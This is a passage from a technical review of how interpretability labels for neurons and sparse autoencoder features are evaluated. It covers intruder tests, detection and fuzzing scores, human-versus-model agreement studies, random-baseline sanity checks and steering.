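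To find out how common this was, the team collected about 625,000 sentences from four datasets. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences and noted any pattern they saw. A set contained either a neuron's top sentences, the top sentences for a random direction (a randomly weighted sum of the 768 numbers), or sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which dataset a set came from but not how the team had chosen the sentences.

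| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 80% | 8% |
| Highest value along a random direction | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 14% | 38% |

Top-activating sentences clearly had more in common than random ones. But neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets, and random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did. We have no reason to expect a random direction to represent a concept, so a clear pattern in a unit's top-activating sentences is weak evidence that the unit represents one.

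Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. It gives sentences about similar things similar lists of numbers, so those farthest in any direction are often alike. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the farthest sentences in one dataset have little to do with those in another. The annotators' habits also contributed. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another, who sometimes noted more than one pattern per set, found 40 in 25.

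Some patterns did hold across datasets. The team took 915 common tokens and checked whether each became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% showed it in all four datasets, which is still far more than chance would produce, so more than nine in ten of the trends in any one dataset did not hold in all the others.

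The team recommends testing interpretations on several datasets. They studied neurons, using one activation per sentence. SAE features that fire on a few specific tokens may be less likely to have interpretations that hold on only one dataset, but raters who see examples from a single dataset can't notice when this happens.

### Similar text that leaves a feature silent

Activating examples can't show how much similar text a feature ignores, so Tian and colleagues measured this for thousands of SAE features in four steps:

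1. Find 15 short texts that activate the feature, ten of them its top examples and five from a draw that favors stronger activations.
2. Ask a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to write ten new texts that share whatever the 15 have in common and vary in the same ways.
3. Run the new texts through the original model and record whether the feature fires.
4. Calculate the share of new texts that activate it.

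Tian and colleagues call this share the feature's sensitivity. It is close to precision as defined here, except that the new texts have to fit the examples rather than a label. A label that is too broad can lower precision, and they wanted to measure the feature separately from that kind of mistake. In early trials, adding an automatic label to the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general. Sensitivity is therefore roughly the precision that a very good label would have, and an actual label's precision may be lower.

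For their main analysis, the team sampled 10,000 of the roughly one million features in an SAE trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. They kept the 2,061 that fired often enough to supply 15 examples and still fired on at least 90% of those examples after shortening. Most had high sensitivity. Of the 2,061 features, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on the automatic *SAEBench* label test, but 82 of these high scorers fired on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth.

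That is 6% and 2% of the features with good label scores, so serious failures were uncommon in this sample. They may be more common in the SAE as a whole, because the team left out rare features and features that depend on a long stretch of earlier text. The method may also have caused some of the failures. Eight features with high label scores fired on none of the new texts, but three of them may have failed to fire because the texts began with the words that should have activated them.

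Wider SAEs, which have more features, had lower sensitivity. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million, so the share of similar texts that a feature misses roughly doubled. Feature absorption is one known way a feature can miss such texts, as when the "mammal" feature does not activate on "pig". A rater who saw only text that activates the "mammal" feature could still find the feature perfectly clear.

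### Did people think the texts were similar?

Failure to activate on a new text counts against a feature only if the text resembles the feature's examples. Tian and colleagues therefore had people compare each of 102 texts with the examples for a feature whose label scored at least 0.9. The annotators didn't know where the texts came from, and rated each one "indistinguishable", "closely related", "weakly related" or "unrelated".

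| Text | Number | Rated "indistinguishable" |
|---|---|---|
| Real text that activates the feature | 24 | 83% |
| New text that failed to activate it | 62 | 79% |
| New text written for a different feature | 16 | 0% |

The difference between 83% and 79% is about one text in 24. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated to the examples. The annotators rated all 16 texts for other features as weakly related or unrelated, so they could also recognize texts that did not belong.

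If asked whether the feature fires on each text, these annotators would probably have said yes for most of the 62, and each yes would have been wrong. This is the clearest evidence here that people can understand what a feature's examples have in common and still predict its activations poorly. It doesn't show how often people would be wrong in general, because the team deliberately chose texts that had failed to activate the feature. The features also qualified through an automatic test rather than human ratings, so the study doesn't directly compare a feature's rating with its sensitivity.

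Ratings can also be too low. In the 2020 experiment, people rated the synthetic images no higher than neutral, but the images still helped them choose the right photograph.

### What ratings can add

Rating features takes less work than running prediction experiments on people. One person can rate a feature in a single judgment, and nobody has to prepare new inputs with known answers, whereas the prediction study of nine image networks collected 30 answers for every unit. Rating still takes more work than automatic scoring, and Bricken and colleagues attributed their small sample to the labor involved.

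People can also notice patterns that an automatic test misses. Tian and colleagues looked at features with high sensitivity but low scores on the label test. They found that most seemed interpretable, and attributed the low scores mainly to noise in the test. Bricken and colleagues mention features that made no sense at first but became clear on closer inspection. A person can also reject a vague or confusing label, even if a language model predicts well from it.

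Another argument for ratings is that a feature can be easy to predict without being interesting. Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights of their language model, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the new features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file", so a label that named the token would predict them very well. A person can see that such a feature reveals little about the model, but the rating will reflect this only if the rubric covers more than clarity. On the 14-point rubric, the feature could still earn 11 points for confidence, fit and specificity, and would lose points only if its effects on the output made no sense.

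High prediction scores also don't show whether a feature is broad enough to be useful. One of the team's SAEs had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. All of them could score well even if such fine distinctions were not worth having. A rater can judge whether they are, though the rubric gives more points to specific interpretations and none for breadth.

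Usefulness depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to change a model's behavior needs to know how a feature affects the output, and the text that activates the feature is often a poor guide to that. Liu and colleagues examined 215 features whose input and output descriptions had both passed their tests. For 70.7% of these features, the two descriptions expressed different concepts. A rater can take this difference into account, but a score for predicting activations doesn't measure it.

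Researchers can also use prediction to test labels of output effects. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude a unit's label and asked whether the unit makes a particular token more likely, with half of the tokens drawn at random. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. *Jumping Ahead* cautions that it is unclear how closely either human ratings or simulation scores track the properties that make an SAE useful.

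## Finding the odd example out, with no label at all

A label can predict a feature's activations poorly either because the feature fires on unrelated texts, so that no label could do well, or because it follows a clear pattern that the label misses. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tried to separate these cases by leaving out the label. In their intruder test, the participant sees several texts that activate a feature and one that does not, and has to find the odd one out.

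### Why leave out the label

A label's score depends partly on who wrote the label and how they worded it. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) used four automatic methods to score labels for SAE features of two language models, varying the text collection, the random draw of activating examples, the model that wrote the labels and the wording. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the SAE did.

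Leaving out the label removes only some of this variation. When van der Ben and colleagues changed the label-writing model, stable differences between features still accounted for 57% of the variation in simulation scores for one language model and 44% for the other. When they drew new activating examples, that share fell to about zero. The intruder test needs no label, but its results still depend on which examples the researcher draws.

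Paulo and Belrose also make the more philosophical objection that scoring a label assumes an understandable feature has a meaning that fits into a short sentence. They call a feature interpretable if a person can tell activating from non-activating examples, whether or not the person can say how. Participants in the 2020 image experiment could often do this.

### A test from topic models

The idea comes from research on topic models, programs that find recurring themes in a collection of documents. Each topic is a list of words with probabilities, and researchers had mostly assumed that these lists made sense to people. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested this assumption with a task they called word intrusion. They mixed a topic's five most probable words with one intruder and asked people which word did not belong. The intruder was improbable in that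 topic but probable in another, so it would not stand out just because it was rare.

Most people readily pick out "apple" as the intruder among "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow". If a topic's words have nothing in common, people have to guess, and they find the intruder one time in six. Eight crowdworkers judged each set of words. In one set, seven of them chose "taxis", which looked out of place beside "legislation" and "republican" but was one of the topic's own words. That topic scored very low, despite the near-agreement, because the model's grouping did not match theirs.

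Topic models that better predicted the words of new documents often had topics in which people found fewer intruders. A model can therefore become more accurate while its parts become harder for people to understand. Zimmermann and colleagues later found the same in image networks.

Researchers then applied the task to word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. *SPINE* (2017) took the four words with the highest values in one dimension and added an intruder. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which people found 57% of intruders for ordinary dimensions and 71% for sparse ones. SAE features are similar sparse dimensions.

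### One item

Paulo and Belrose used passages of 32 tokens instead of single words, because many features fire on more than one token in a passage. They divided each feature's activations into ten equal groups by strength. For each item, they drew four texts from one randomly chosen group, so the four activate the feature about equally strongly. The fifth text activates some other feature but not this one.

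Brackets highlight the tokens on which the feature fires. The intruder has highlighted tokens too, chosen at random, and about as many as the other texts have on average. Here is an invented and shortened item for a feature that responds to units of measurement:

1. ordered forty [tons] of gravel for the new road
2. stayed three [days] in the harbor before sailing
3. her brother [walked] to the station without a coat
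4. stir in two hundred [grams] of butter
5. a cable at least six [meters] long

The intruder is the third text. A participant guessing at random would pick it 20% of the time. A participant can solve the item without thinking of the phrase "units of measurement". The feature's score is the share of its items that the participant gets right, averaged over the deciles.

The highlighting shows which part of each text matters, but it could also reveal the answer. If a feature usually fires on several neighboring tokens, randomly scattered highlights may look wrong whatever the text is about. Chen found a similar clue in fuzzing, where a language model judges whether highlighted tokens fit a label. A rule that only checked whether the middle token was highlighted scored 97.9% on 500 GPT-2 features, using highlights that Chen reconstructed from the software. The language models that read the labels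 scored 83.8%. Chen did not examine the intruder test, so it is unclear whether highlighting raises scores there.

### How often people found the intruder

Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves, on 56 features from SAEs trained on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They later published a version with 105 features (Paulo and Belrose, 2026), and the results hardly changed.

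| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Features judged by people | 56 | 105 |
| Average human accuracy | 65% | 64% |
| Accuracy at the highest activations | 78% | 78% |
| Rank correlation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.83 |

In both versions, a third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. The examples for most of these features therefore have something visible in common.

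Accuracy here can't be compared directly with accuracy in the image experiments, because the chance of guessing correctly differs. If participants either recognize the intruder or guess among the five texts, 65% accuracy means they recognize it in (65 − 20) ÷ 80 = 56% of items. With two options, the same recognition rate would give 78% accuracy, close to the 80% that people reached with photographs for nine image networks. The comparison is rough, and the texts came from the whole range of activations, while the photographs came from the extremes.

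Accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower for the weakest activations than for the strongest, but still well above chance. For the features with the highest overall scores, it stayed above 75% even in the weakest deciles. People had also done worse with less extreme images, but the reference images in that test still came from the extremes, whereas the four activating texts in the intruder test all come from the same decile. A feature that responds strongly to one thing and weakly to another could therefore pass at both levels, even though someone who had studied only its top examples would predict its weak activations badly.

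Scores for individual features are imprecise because people judged only 10 to 20 items for most of them. If a feature's true accuracy is 65%, its measured score would typically be off by 11 to 15 points. This affects the averages less than the shares of very good and very poor features, because chance alone moves some features across the 80% and 30% cutoffs.

The participants had also designed the test, which matters more. They knew what SAE features tend to look like and had an interest in the test working. They could also learn a feature's pattern over several items, though they mixed the features at random to limit this. Ordinary readers might do worse, especially on features for computer code or technical terms. Chang and colleagues had to remove proper nouns from their topics because recognizing them required too much encyclopedic knowledge.

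The model's small size is another limitation, because a model with 135 million parameters may represent simpler patterns than a large one, and simple patterns are easier to spot. The 2026 version also includes features from the larger Gemma 2 9B, but only language models judged those.

### Agreement with a language model and between people

Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same test with 50 items per feature. Its scores ranked the features much as people's scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.85. People usually scored higher than Claude, which Paulo and Belrose find encouraging because it suggests that Claude wasn't relying on patterns too convoluted for people to see. A stronger model might rely on such patterns, and its high scores would then no longer show that people could find the intruder.

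Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model they tried, was not a good substitute for people. It found only 27% of the intruders, and its scores correlated with people's at 0.64 in the first version and 0.52 in the second.

Paulo and Belrose also compared two people's scores on 40 features, with three to five items per feature. The two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87, and Claude's correlations with them were 0.86 and 0.69. A correlation of 0.87 is surprisingly high for so few items. For example, if the features' true accuracies had a standard deviation of 25 points, two people judging separate sets of four items per feature would have an expected correlation of only about 0.6. The two people may have judged the same items, or the result may be partly luck. Either way, it is weak evidence of how closely people in general would agree.

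A language model can also fail the test for reasons unrelated to the feature. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, used the test on a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. They first tested 20 features known to respond to a single amino acid, one of the building blocks of proteins. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 17% of the intruders when its answers were limited to 16 tokens and 97% when the limit was 512.

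Research on topic models shows the risk of checking a substitute for human tests once and then relying on it. Researchers replaced word intrusion with an automatic measure of how often a topic's words occur together, which had agreed with people on older topic models. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, reviewed 40 papers on newer models and found that none had systematically tested topics on people. Hoyle and colleagues ran such tests and found that the automatic measure ranked some models above others when people's answers showed no clear difference between them.

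### Intruders from another activation level

In a second version of the test, all five texts activate the feature, but the intruder comes from a different decile of activation strength. This can show whether the feature's meaning changes with strength. The judge was Llama 3.1 70B, and the 2026 version covers 3,700 features.

If a feature is on-off and responds to a single thing, its strong and weak examples should look alike, and the judge should find the intruder only 20% of the time. For a graded feature, such as one for how angry a text sounds, examples from distant deciles should be easier to tell apart than examples from neighboring ones. A furious text among mildly annoyed ones should also be about as easy to find as a mildly annoyed text among furious ones.

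When four texts came from the strongest decile and the intruder from the weakest, Llama found the intruder 51% of the time. In the reverse case, it was right only about 13% of the time, worse than guessing. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features can't be both on-off and limited to one meaning, but they found no clear evidence of purely graded features either.

The result may be lopsided because strong examples share a clear pattern while weak ones vary more. A weak example would then stand out among strong ones, but a strong example among weak ones may look like the most typical of the five, so the judge picks one of the others. The experiment cannot confirm this explanation, and nobody repeated the experiment with people.

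Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, give an example consistent with this explanation. One feature of a transcoder trained on the same small model fires inside the documentation of Python code in the top seven deciles of its activation range, and in all sorts of contexts below that. They then trained binary transcoders, whose features can only be 0 or 1 and so have no weak activations. The average feature became easier to label, but more features fired extremely often with no visible pattern, including one that fired on over half of all tokens. When they gave frequent features more weight, the binary features scored slightly worse than ordinary ones. They suspect that the information previously carried by weak activations had moved into these very frequent features.

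### Seeing a pattern and putting it into words

Finding the intruder shows that a feature's examples have something visible in common, but the participant may have only a rough idea of what it is. One SAE feature described earlier fires on the apostrophe in "don't" but not on the one in "I'll". Someone who thought the feature responded to all apostrophes would still find most intruders, because few unrelated texts would have an apostrophe highlighted.

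More than one pattern may also fit the examples. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues give the set "apple", "orange" and "android". The intruder is "android" if the pattern is fruits, but "orange" if it is operating systems. Four texts narrow the possibilities more than two words do, but they can still share a subject or style unrelated to why the feature fires.

General resemblance among the examples may be enough to pass the intruder test. For the 2026 version, Paulo and Belrose scored features with a method much like the Machine Interpretability Score for images, using a small model they had adapted to compare texts. These scores correlated at 0.78 with people's accuracy on the test, though the method doesn't require stating what the examples share. Scores from the standard model they used in 2025 correlated at only 0.48, probably in part because that model could not interpret the highlighting.

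A high score on the intruder test doesn't guarantee a high score for the label. In the 2026 version, people's accuracy correlated at 0.77 with fuzzing scores but only 0.48 with detection scores, for which a model uses the label to judge whole texts. Some of the gap may come from poor labels and some from differences between the tasks. The design of *Word Equations* (2020) could help separate these causes. Its participants did word intrusion both with and without the dimension's label as a hint, so the difference in accuracy measures what the label adds.

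Jedryszek and Crook tested descriptions separately from the examples. Of 141 protein features, 17 passed the intruder test, meaning accuracy was at least 50%. A rule that compared only which amino acids were highlighted found 36.3% of all intruders, slightly more than Claude's 34.3%. With this rule, 16 of the 17 features also passed. Claude then wrote a description of each feature, usually naming an amino acid and the context in which the feature fires on it, such as a place where the protein binds zinc.

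The amino acid was right for all 17 features. Jedryszek and Crook could check the context against databases of known protein sites for 16 of them, and it was right for 11. Some of the five failures may be due to too little data. They recommend choosing intruders with the same amino acid highlighted, to test whether a judge recognizes context.

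## People repeating the language model's prediction task

The intruder test doesn't use the label. To test labels for millions of features, researchers mostly use detection and fuzzing, in which a language model makes yes-or-no predictions from the label. Three studies from 2026 had people make similar predictions, partly to check whether the model is a fair substitute for people.

### How detection and fuzzing work

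In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), a language model first writes a label for a feature from 40 32-token texts that activate it. In a test called detection, a judge then reads the label and several new texts, and picks the ones it predicts will activate the feature. For example, one label describes movement or change, "often indicating a return, reversal, or shift". The judge should pick a text that contains "We needed to go back" and reject one about the "baritone Christopher Dylan".

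In an early version of the method, EleutherAI used 70 texts per feature for detection. It ranked the activating texts by activation strength, divided them into ten groups and drew five from each, then added 20 random texts on which the feature is inactive. The judge saw a random mix of five texts at a time. Because the feature is active on most of the texts, EleutherAI calculated accuracy separately for active and inactive texts and averaged the two. A judge that always answers yes gets 50% on this balanced accuracy.

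In fuzzing, every text activates the feature, and the judge decides whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate it. EleutherAI drew seven texts from each of the ten groups and highlighted the activating tokens in five of the seven and randomly chosen non-activating tokens in the other two.

Detection and fuzzing reveal different faults in a label. Detection doesn't require the judge to know which token activates the feature, so a label that gets only the subject of the text right can still score well. A label that names the right token but omits the context can pass fuzzing more easily. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A judge given the label "the word 'stop'" would identify the correct highlights in every fuzzing item, but in detection would also accept "bus stop".

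When these early tests used fuzzing, the judge mostly failed to reject texts with the wrong tokens highlighted, even though EleutherAI had chosen those tokens at random. EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard for the judge. If so, a low fuzzing score does not necessarily mean that the label is bad.

### Why they replaced simulation

In simulation, the judge has to predict a number for every token, which requires long instructions and long answers. To score one feature on five texts, EleutherAI's judge had to read about 24,000 tokens for simulation and about 800 for detection or fuzzing. At July 2024 prices, scoring a million features this way with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost $96,000 with simulation and $2,540 with either detection or fuzzing. Researchers can use the savings to test each label on more texts, including texts that activate the feature only weakly.

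Paulo and colleagues also argue that yes-or-no answers lose little information. By their estimate, an SAE feature fires on less than 0.01% of texts. Someone who predicted zero whenever the feature is off, and its average active value whenever it is on, would account for most of the variation in its activation. In EleutherAI's tests, the average of a label's detection and fuzzing scores correlated at 0.61 with its simulation score. The new scores therefore measure something related to simulation, but they don't measure how well a label predicts how strongly a feature fires once it is on.

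### Three studies with people

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked people to predict features of a language model. *Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) used features from a search system for medical texts, and *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) used features of an image network.

| | Features | Who wrote the labels people used | Inactive examples |
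|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 30, sampled from two kinds of SAE | The participants | Mostly unrelated texts, in the set they print |
| Bouchacourt and Brison | 30, drawn at random from the 60 with the highest automatic scores | A language model | Medical passages on which the feature is off |
| Chiaburu and colleagues | 2 of the most active | The participants | Parts of photographs, half of them chosen at random |

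Only the medical study gave people the labels the judge used. In the other two, participants looked at activating examples and wrote a label before making predictions. Those two studies compare people and models on the whole task, so a difference in their results could come from either the label or the prediction.

### 97% agreement, and a correlation of 0.74

Jin and colleagues developed a way to train SAEs with less feature absorption, the problem in which a "mammal" feature stops firing on "pig". They wanted to show that their method left features as easy to label as before, and used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the judge. To check the judge, they recruited three people at a university. Each saw the same activating texts as the labeling model, wrote a one-sentence label of up to 30 words, and then marked which of 15 new texts they expected to activate the feature. With 30 features, each person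 made 450 predictions.

The three annotators gave the same answer as GPT-5-mini in 97.8%, 96.7% and 97.6% of 450 cases, disagreeing in 10, 15 and 11. The agreement is impressive because the people and the model worked from different labels.

People and GPT-5-mini agreed less closely on the scores of single features. A feature's score is the share of its 15 texts that the predictor got right, and the correlation between people's scores and GPT-5-mini's was 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86 for the three annotators. The two results are compatible because GPT-5-mini averaged about 92% on these kinds of SAE, or roughly one mistake per feature, so many features probably had almost the same score. One different answer moves a score by 6.7 percentage points, enough to change the order of two such features. GPT-5-mini is therefore a good substitute for these annotators when researchers average over many features,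 but it is less reliable for determining which of two features people would predict better.

People also seem to have shared most of the judge's mistakes. If the 30 features were typical, GPT-5-mini was wrong on about 35 of the 450 questions, so an annotator who disagreed with it on at most 15 must have made at least 20 of the same mistakes. When a person and a model independently make the same mistake from different labels, it probably comes from the feature or its examples more than from the judge's reading of the label, so a more capable judge would not remove it.

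### How easy texts raise agreement

The paper prints one of the test sets, for a feature labeled as firing on words for round or circular shapes. Six of the 15 texts contain "round" or "circular". The other nine are about topics such as stock traders, Facebook and an American football team. Almost anyone could sort this set by looking for those two words. The only doubtful text mentions the eleventh round of a motorcycle racing series. No text describes a wheel or a dome, so the set doesn't test whether the feature responds to the shape or only to the words.

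A person and a judge have almost no opportunity to disagree about the nine unrelated texts. If *e* is the share of texts this easy, and *a* is the agreement on the rest, the overall agreement is

*e* + (1 − *e*) × *a*

Two predictors who agree on every easy text but only 70% of the harder ones would agree on 94% of a set in which four out of five texts are easy. The correction for easy texts is smaller in Jin and colleagues' study. If every test set resembled the printed one, and all the disagreements concerned the six texts that mention something round, agreement on those six would still average 93%. But few of those six are hard, so the study doesn't show how often people and GPT-5-mini would agree on texts that nearly fit a label.

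### Five medical experts

Bouchacourt and Brison, of the health company Doctolib, trained SAEs on the lists of numbers that a medical search system uses to represent questions and passages. Each feature has one activation per passage. For each feature, a small medical language model was given five passages and five questions that activate it strongly, and two passages that do not. The model then labeled the feature with a topic, a short description and some keywords.

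The same model then acted as the judge and estimated the probability that a feature fires on a new text. On passages from the training collection, the average correlation between its estimates and the correct answers was 0.44. A list of the words most characteristic of the activating texts, without a description, did just as well. With the activating examples instead of a label, the correlation was 0.31. Labels built on this collection also helped predict activations in five other medical collections, but the correlations were lower, between 0.23 and 0.33.

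Five medical experts read labels for 30 features and rated whether each of 30 passages was active, from 1 (definitely not) to 4 (definitely yes). The average of the five ratings was correct for 27 of the 30 passages (all 15 inactive ones and 12 of the 15 active ones). The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.92, meaning that a randomly chosen active passage had a 92% chance of a higher average rating than a randomly chosen inactive one.

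This is the most direct evidence of the three that people can use a model's labels, but the features were unusually favorable. The paper's main SAE had about 2,400 features with automatic scores, so the top 60 would be the best 2.5%. The judge had already predicted these features well, so the experiment can't show how people do on features that the judge predicts badly. The automatic scores also used at most six texts per feature, so some features probably reached the top group by luck.

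The choice of passages also raised the experts' score. A passage counted as active only if the feature was among the 20 strongest of the 64 that fire on it, so the experts never had to recognize a weak activation. Averaging five opinions also removes individual mistakes, so a single expert would probably score lower. With only 30 passages, a score of 90% is compatible with a true accuracy between about 74% and 97%.

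Harder passages might have resembled two cases elsewhere in the paper, both of which an expert relying on the labels would probably get wrong. A feature labeled "laboratory" stays at zero on a passage that recommends blood lipid and liver function tests every three months, apparently because the passage never uses the word. A feature labeled "pandemic impact" activates on the question "What is the impact of kidney stones on quality of life?"

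### Branches and water

Chiaburu and colleagues adapted simulation to images. They divided each photograph into a grid of 16 parts and had one model describe every part in words. A second model, Google's Gemma, read the descriptions and activations for every part of five photographs that strongly activate a feature, then wrote a label for the feature. Gemma then predicted the activation in every part of ten other photographs, five that strongly activate the feature and five chosen at random. When the team shuffled the descriptions, the average correlation fell from 0.35 to about zero, so the predictions depended on what the parts showed.

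The 21 people in the survey did the same task as the language model, but with the photographs instead of descriptions. They rated each part as 0, 1 or 2, for low, medium or high activation. The survey covered only two features of an SAE trained on bird photographs but took 25 minutes on average.

| Feature | Gemma's correlation with the true activations | Participants' average |
|---|---|---|
| Tree branches | 0.66 | 0.51 |
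| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 |

Most participants named the right concept, but Gemma predicted activations more accurately for both features, even though it never saw the photographs. Participants' accuracy varied widely, especially on water, where their correlations had a standard deviation of 0.31. The team concluded that predicting was harder than labeling. One participant saw a clear difference between levels 0 and 1 but could not say what separated level 1 from the level above. A label such as "water" helps a person predict where the feature will activate, but not how strongly.

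The published averages are probably higher than an ordinary group would score. The team excluded five of the 21 participants because their labels were missing or very vague, such as "I don't know". Excluding careless answers is reasonable, but some of these people may have tried and seen no pattern, and such a study should count those failures. The two features were also easy. Gemma's correlation averaged 0.35 across 200 features of the same SAE, about half its correlation on branches.

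To see whether people and Gemma found the same photographs difficult, the team calculated a score for each photograph. People's and Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true relation could be anywhere from weak to very strong. This analysis excludes six of the 20 photographs because the feature was inactive everywhere in them, and a correlation is undefined when the true values are all the same. Leaving them out removed the easiest inactive examples, although not everyone found them easy. Gemma correctly predicted no activation in four of the six, and seven of the 16 remaining participants got all or nearly all of them right.

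### Similar texts that don't activate the feature

Random inactive texts rarely reveal that a label is too broad. If the label is "the word 'stop'", 20 random inactive texts would usually not contain the word, and a careful judge would get a perfect detection score. If all 20 instead contained "stop" in other phrases, the same judge would be wrong about every one, and balanced accuracy would drop to 50%.

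A person who used this label would make the same 20 mistakes. Agreement between the person and the judge could therefore stay at 100% while the accuracy of both fell by half. This matters for all three studies because researchers may take such agreement as evidence that the label is right.

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) tested labels on inactive sentences that closely resemble the activating ones. These sentences were more effective at exposing wrong labels. The test also showed that existing labeling methods tend to produce labels that are too broad and to overlook that a feature may respond to several things. They got better labels by having a model describe a feature in separate components and revise the description step by step.

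EleutherAI had noticed the same weakness in its own scores. In one check, it had a model write ten texts to fit each of 300 labels. For a significant fraction of the labels, the new texts did not activate the feature. Some of these failures may come from the model that wrote the texts, but others probably come from labels that omit a necessary part of the context. EleutherAI also tried using inactive texts that activate other features with similar directions in the SAE. In the medical study, this would have meant asking the experts to tell passages that activate "kidney stones" from passages that activate only "kidney disease". The method needs care because similar features often activate on the same text.

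A test made up entirely of near misses would have the opposite bias, because such texts are rare in ordinary writing. Random inactive texts show how often a label would mislead someone in everyday use, while near misses show whether it describes the right pattern. Reporting a separate score for each would show both.

### High scores from random features

Even an accurate label may describe a feature that reveals little about the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained SAEs with versions in which some parts keep random values, and reports interpretability scores of 0.90 for the trained SAEs and 0.87 for the random versions. A score near 0.9 is therefore weak evidence that training found the concepts a model uses. For a rough comparison, the five kinds of SAE that Jin and colleagues tested averaged between 0.88 and 0.92.

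Researchers can also randomize the language model itself. Bricken and colleagues found single-token features in a model with shuffled weights, and labels for these features would get nearly perfect scores. Researchers need controls like these to tell how much of a score comes from patterns in the text and how much from the model's training.

The choice of measure also affects whether SAE features look better than a network's original units. In the last layer of the image network that Chiaburu and colleagues studied, SAE features scored 0.35 on label prediction and the original units scored 0.28. But the original units scored slightly better, 0.060 against 0.050, on a measure of how similar a unit's activating images are to one another.

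### Label scores and steering

Many researchers want to use features to change a model's behavior, which they call steering. They add a feature's direction to the model's internal state while it writes:

*x* ← *x* + *α m v*

Here *v* is the feature's column in the decoder, *m* is a scale such as the feature's highest activation, and *α* sets the steering strength. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs for three language models and compared each SAE's average label score with how well its features steer. A language model rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 on whether they express the concept (*C*), follow the user's instruction (*I*) and read fluently (*F*). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, 3 ÷ (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*), which is low if any of them is low.

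The team compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. Tau was 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), which means that the SAE with the higher label score in a pair was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if label scores and steering were unrelated. The relation was strongest among SAEs with about 50 active features per token (tau 0.54) and was not significant among those with 520 or more.

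Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most change how confident the model is about its next token. Steering scores at least doubled for all three models, though the best average was only 0.40 out of 2. How much an SAE improved was not clearly related to its label score (tau = −0.07, interval −0.20 to 0.07). Wang and colleagues conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens for the features that steer best. But an SAE that steers badly at first has more room to improve, so its label score could be unrelated to its improvement and still be related to how well it steers after the selection.

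Paulo and colleagues describe a feature of the model Gemma 2 9B whose effect on the model's output is easier to describe than the texts that activate it. Raising the feature makes the model write words to do with reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description, and its label reached a detection score of only 0.6. For such features, they propose scoring a label by how well it fits what the model writes. A judge compares text written with the feature raised to text written without it, and the score measures how much more likely the label seems to the judge after reading the first. Raising a feature enough can make a model repeat the same words whatever the prompt, which would be easy to label, so they recommend comparing only interventions that change the model's output by the same amount.

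## Crowdworkers checking image labels across all activations

Predicting activations takes people a long time, so most human studies of labels for image networks use a quicker task, in which crowdworkers look at the images that activate a neuron most strongly and say whether the label describes them. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues show that this task measures only recall, the share of activating inputs that fit the label. They knew of no human study of labels that had used a more balanced measure, so they later ran one with images from the whole range of activations.

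### What the top examples leave out

Suppose the images that activate a neuron most strongly all show animals, and workers agree that the label "animals" fits each one. The label's recall is then 100%. It would still be 100% if the label were far too broad, with the neuron inactive on nine out of ten animal images, because workers see only images that activate the neuron.

Labels can also be too narrow. If a neuron fires on both trains and insects, the label "trains" covers only part of what it does. Workers who see only the images that activate the neuron most strongly may miss this if insects activate it less strongly than trains do.

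Measuring only recall is practical because people need to judge just a few images for each neuron. To measure precision, someone also has to find images that fit the label but don't activate the neuron, and these could be anywhere in the collection.

### Two ways to damage a label

Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 measures of label quality, covering the evaluations in 19 earlier studies. They took units with a known correct or best available label and damaged each label in two ways. The missing labels test removed the label from a random half of the images it fitted, which made the label too narrow. The extra labels test, described earlier, made the label too broad by doubling the number of images it fitted.

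A good measure should give the damaged label a lower score, and the team required a drop of more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A measure passed if the score dropped that much for more than 90% of units in both tests, with real units and with simulated ones that matched a concept perfectly. The table shows the results for real units from image and language models.

| Measure | Units for which the score fell: missing labels | Units for which the score fell: extra labels |
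|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
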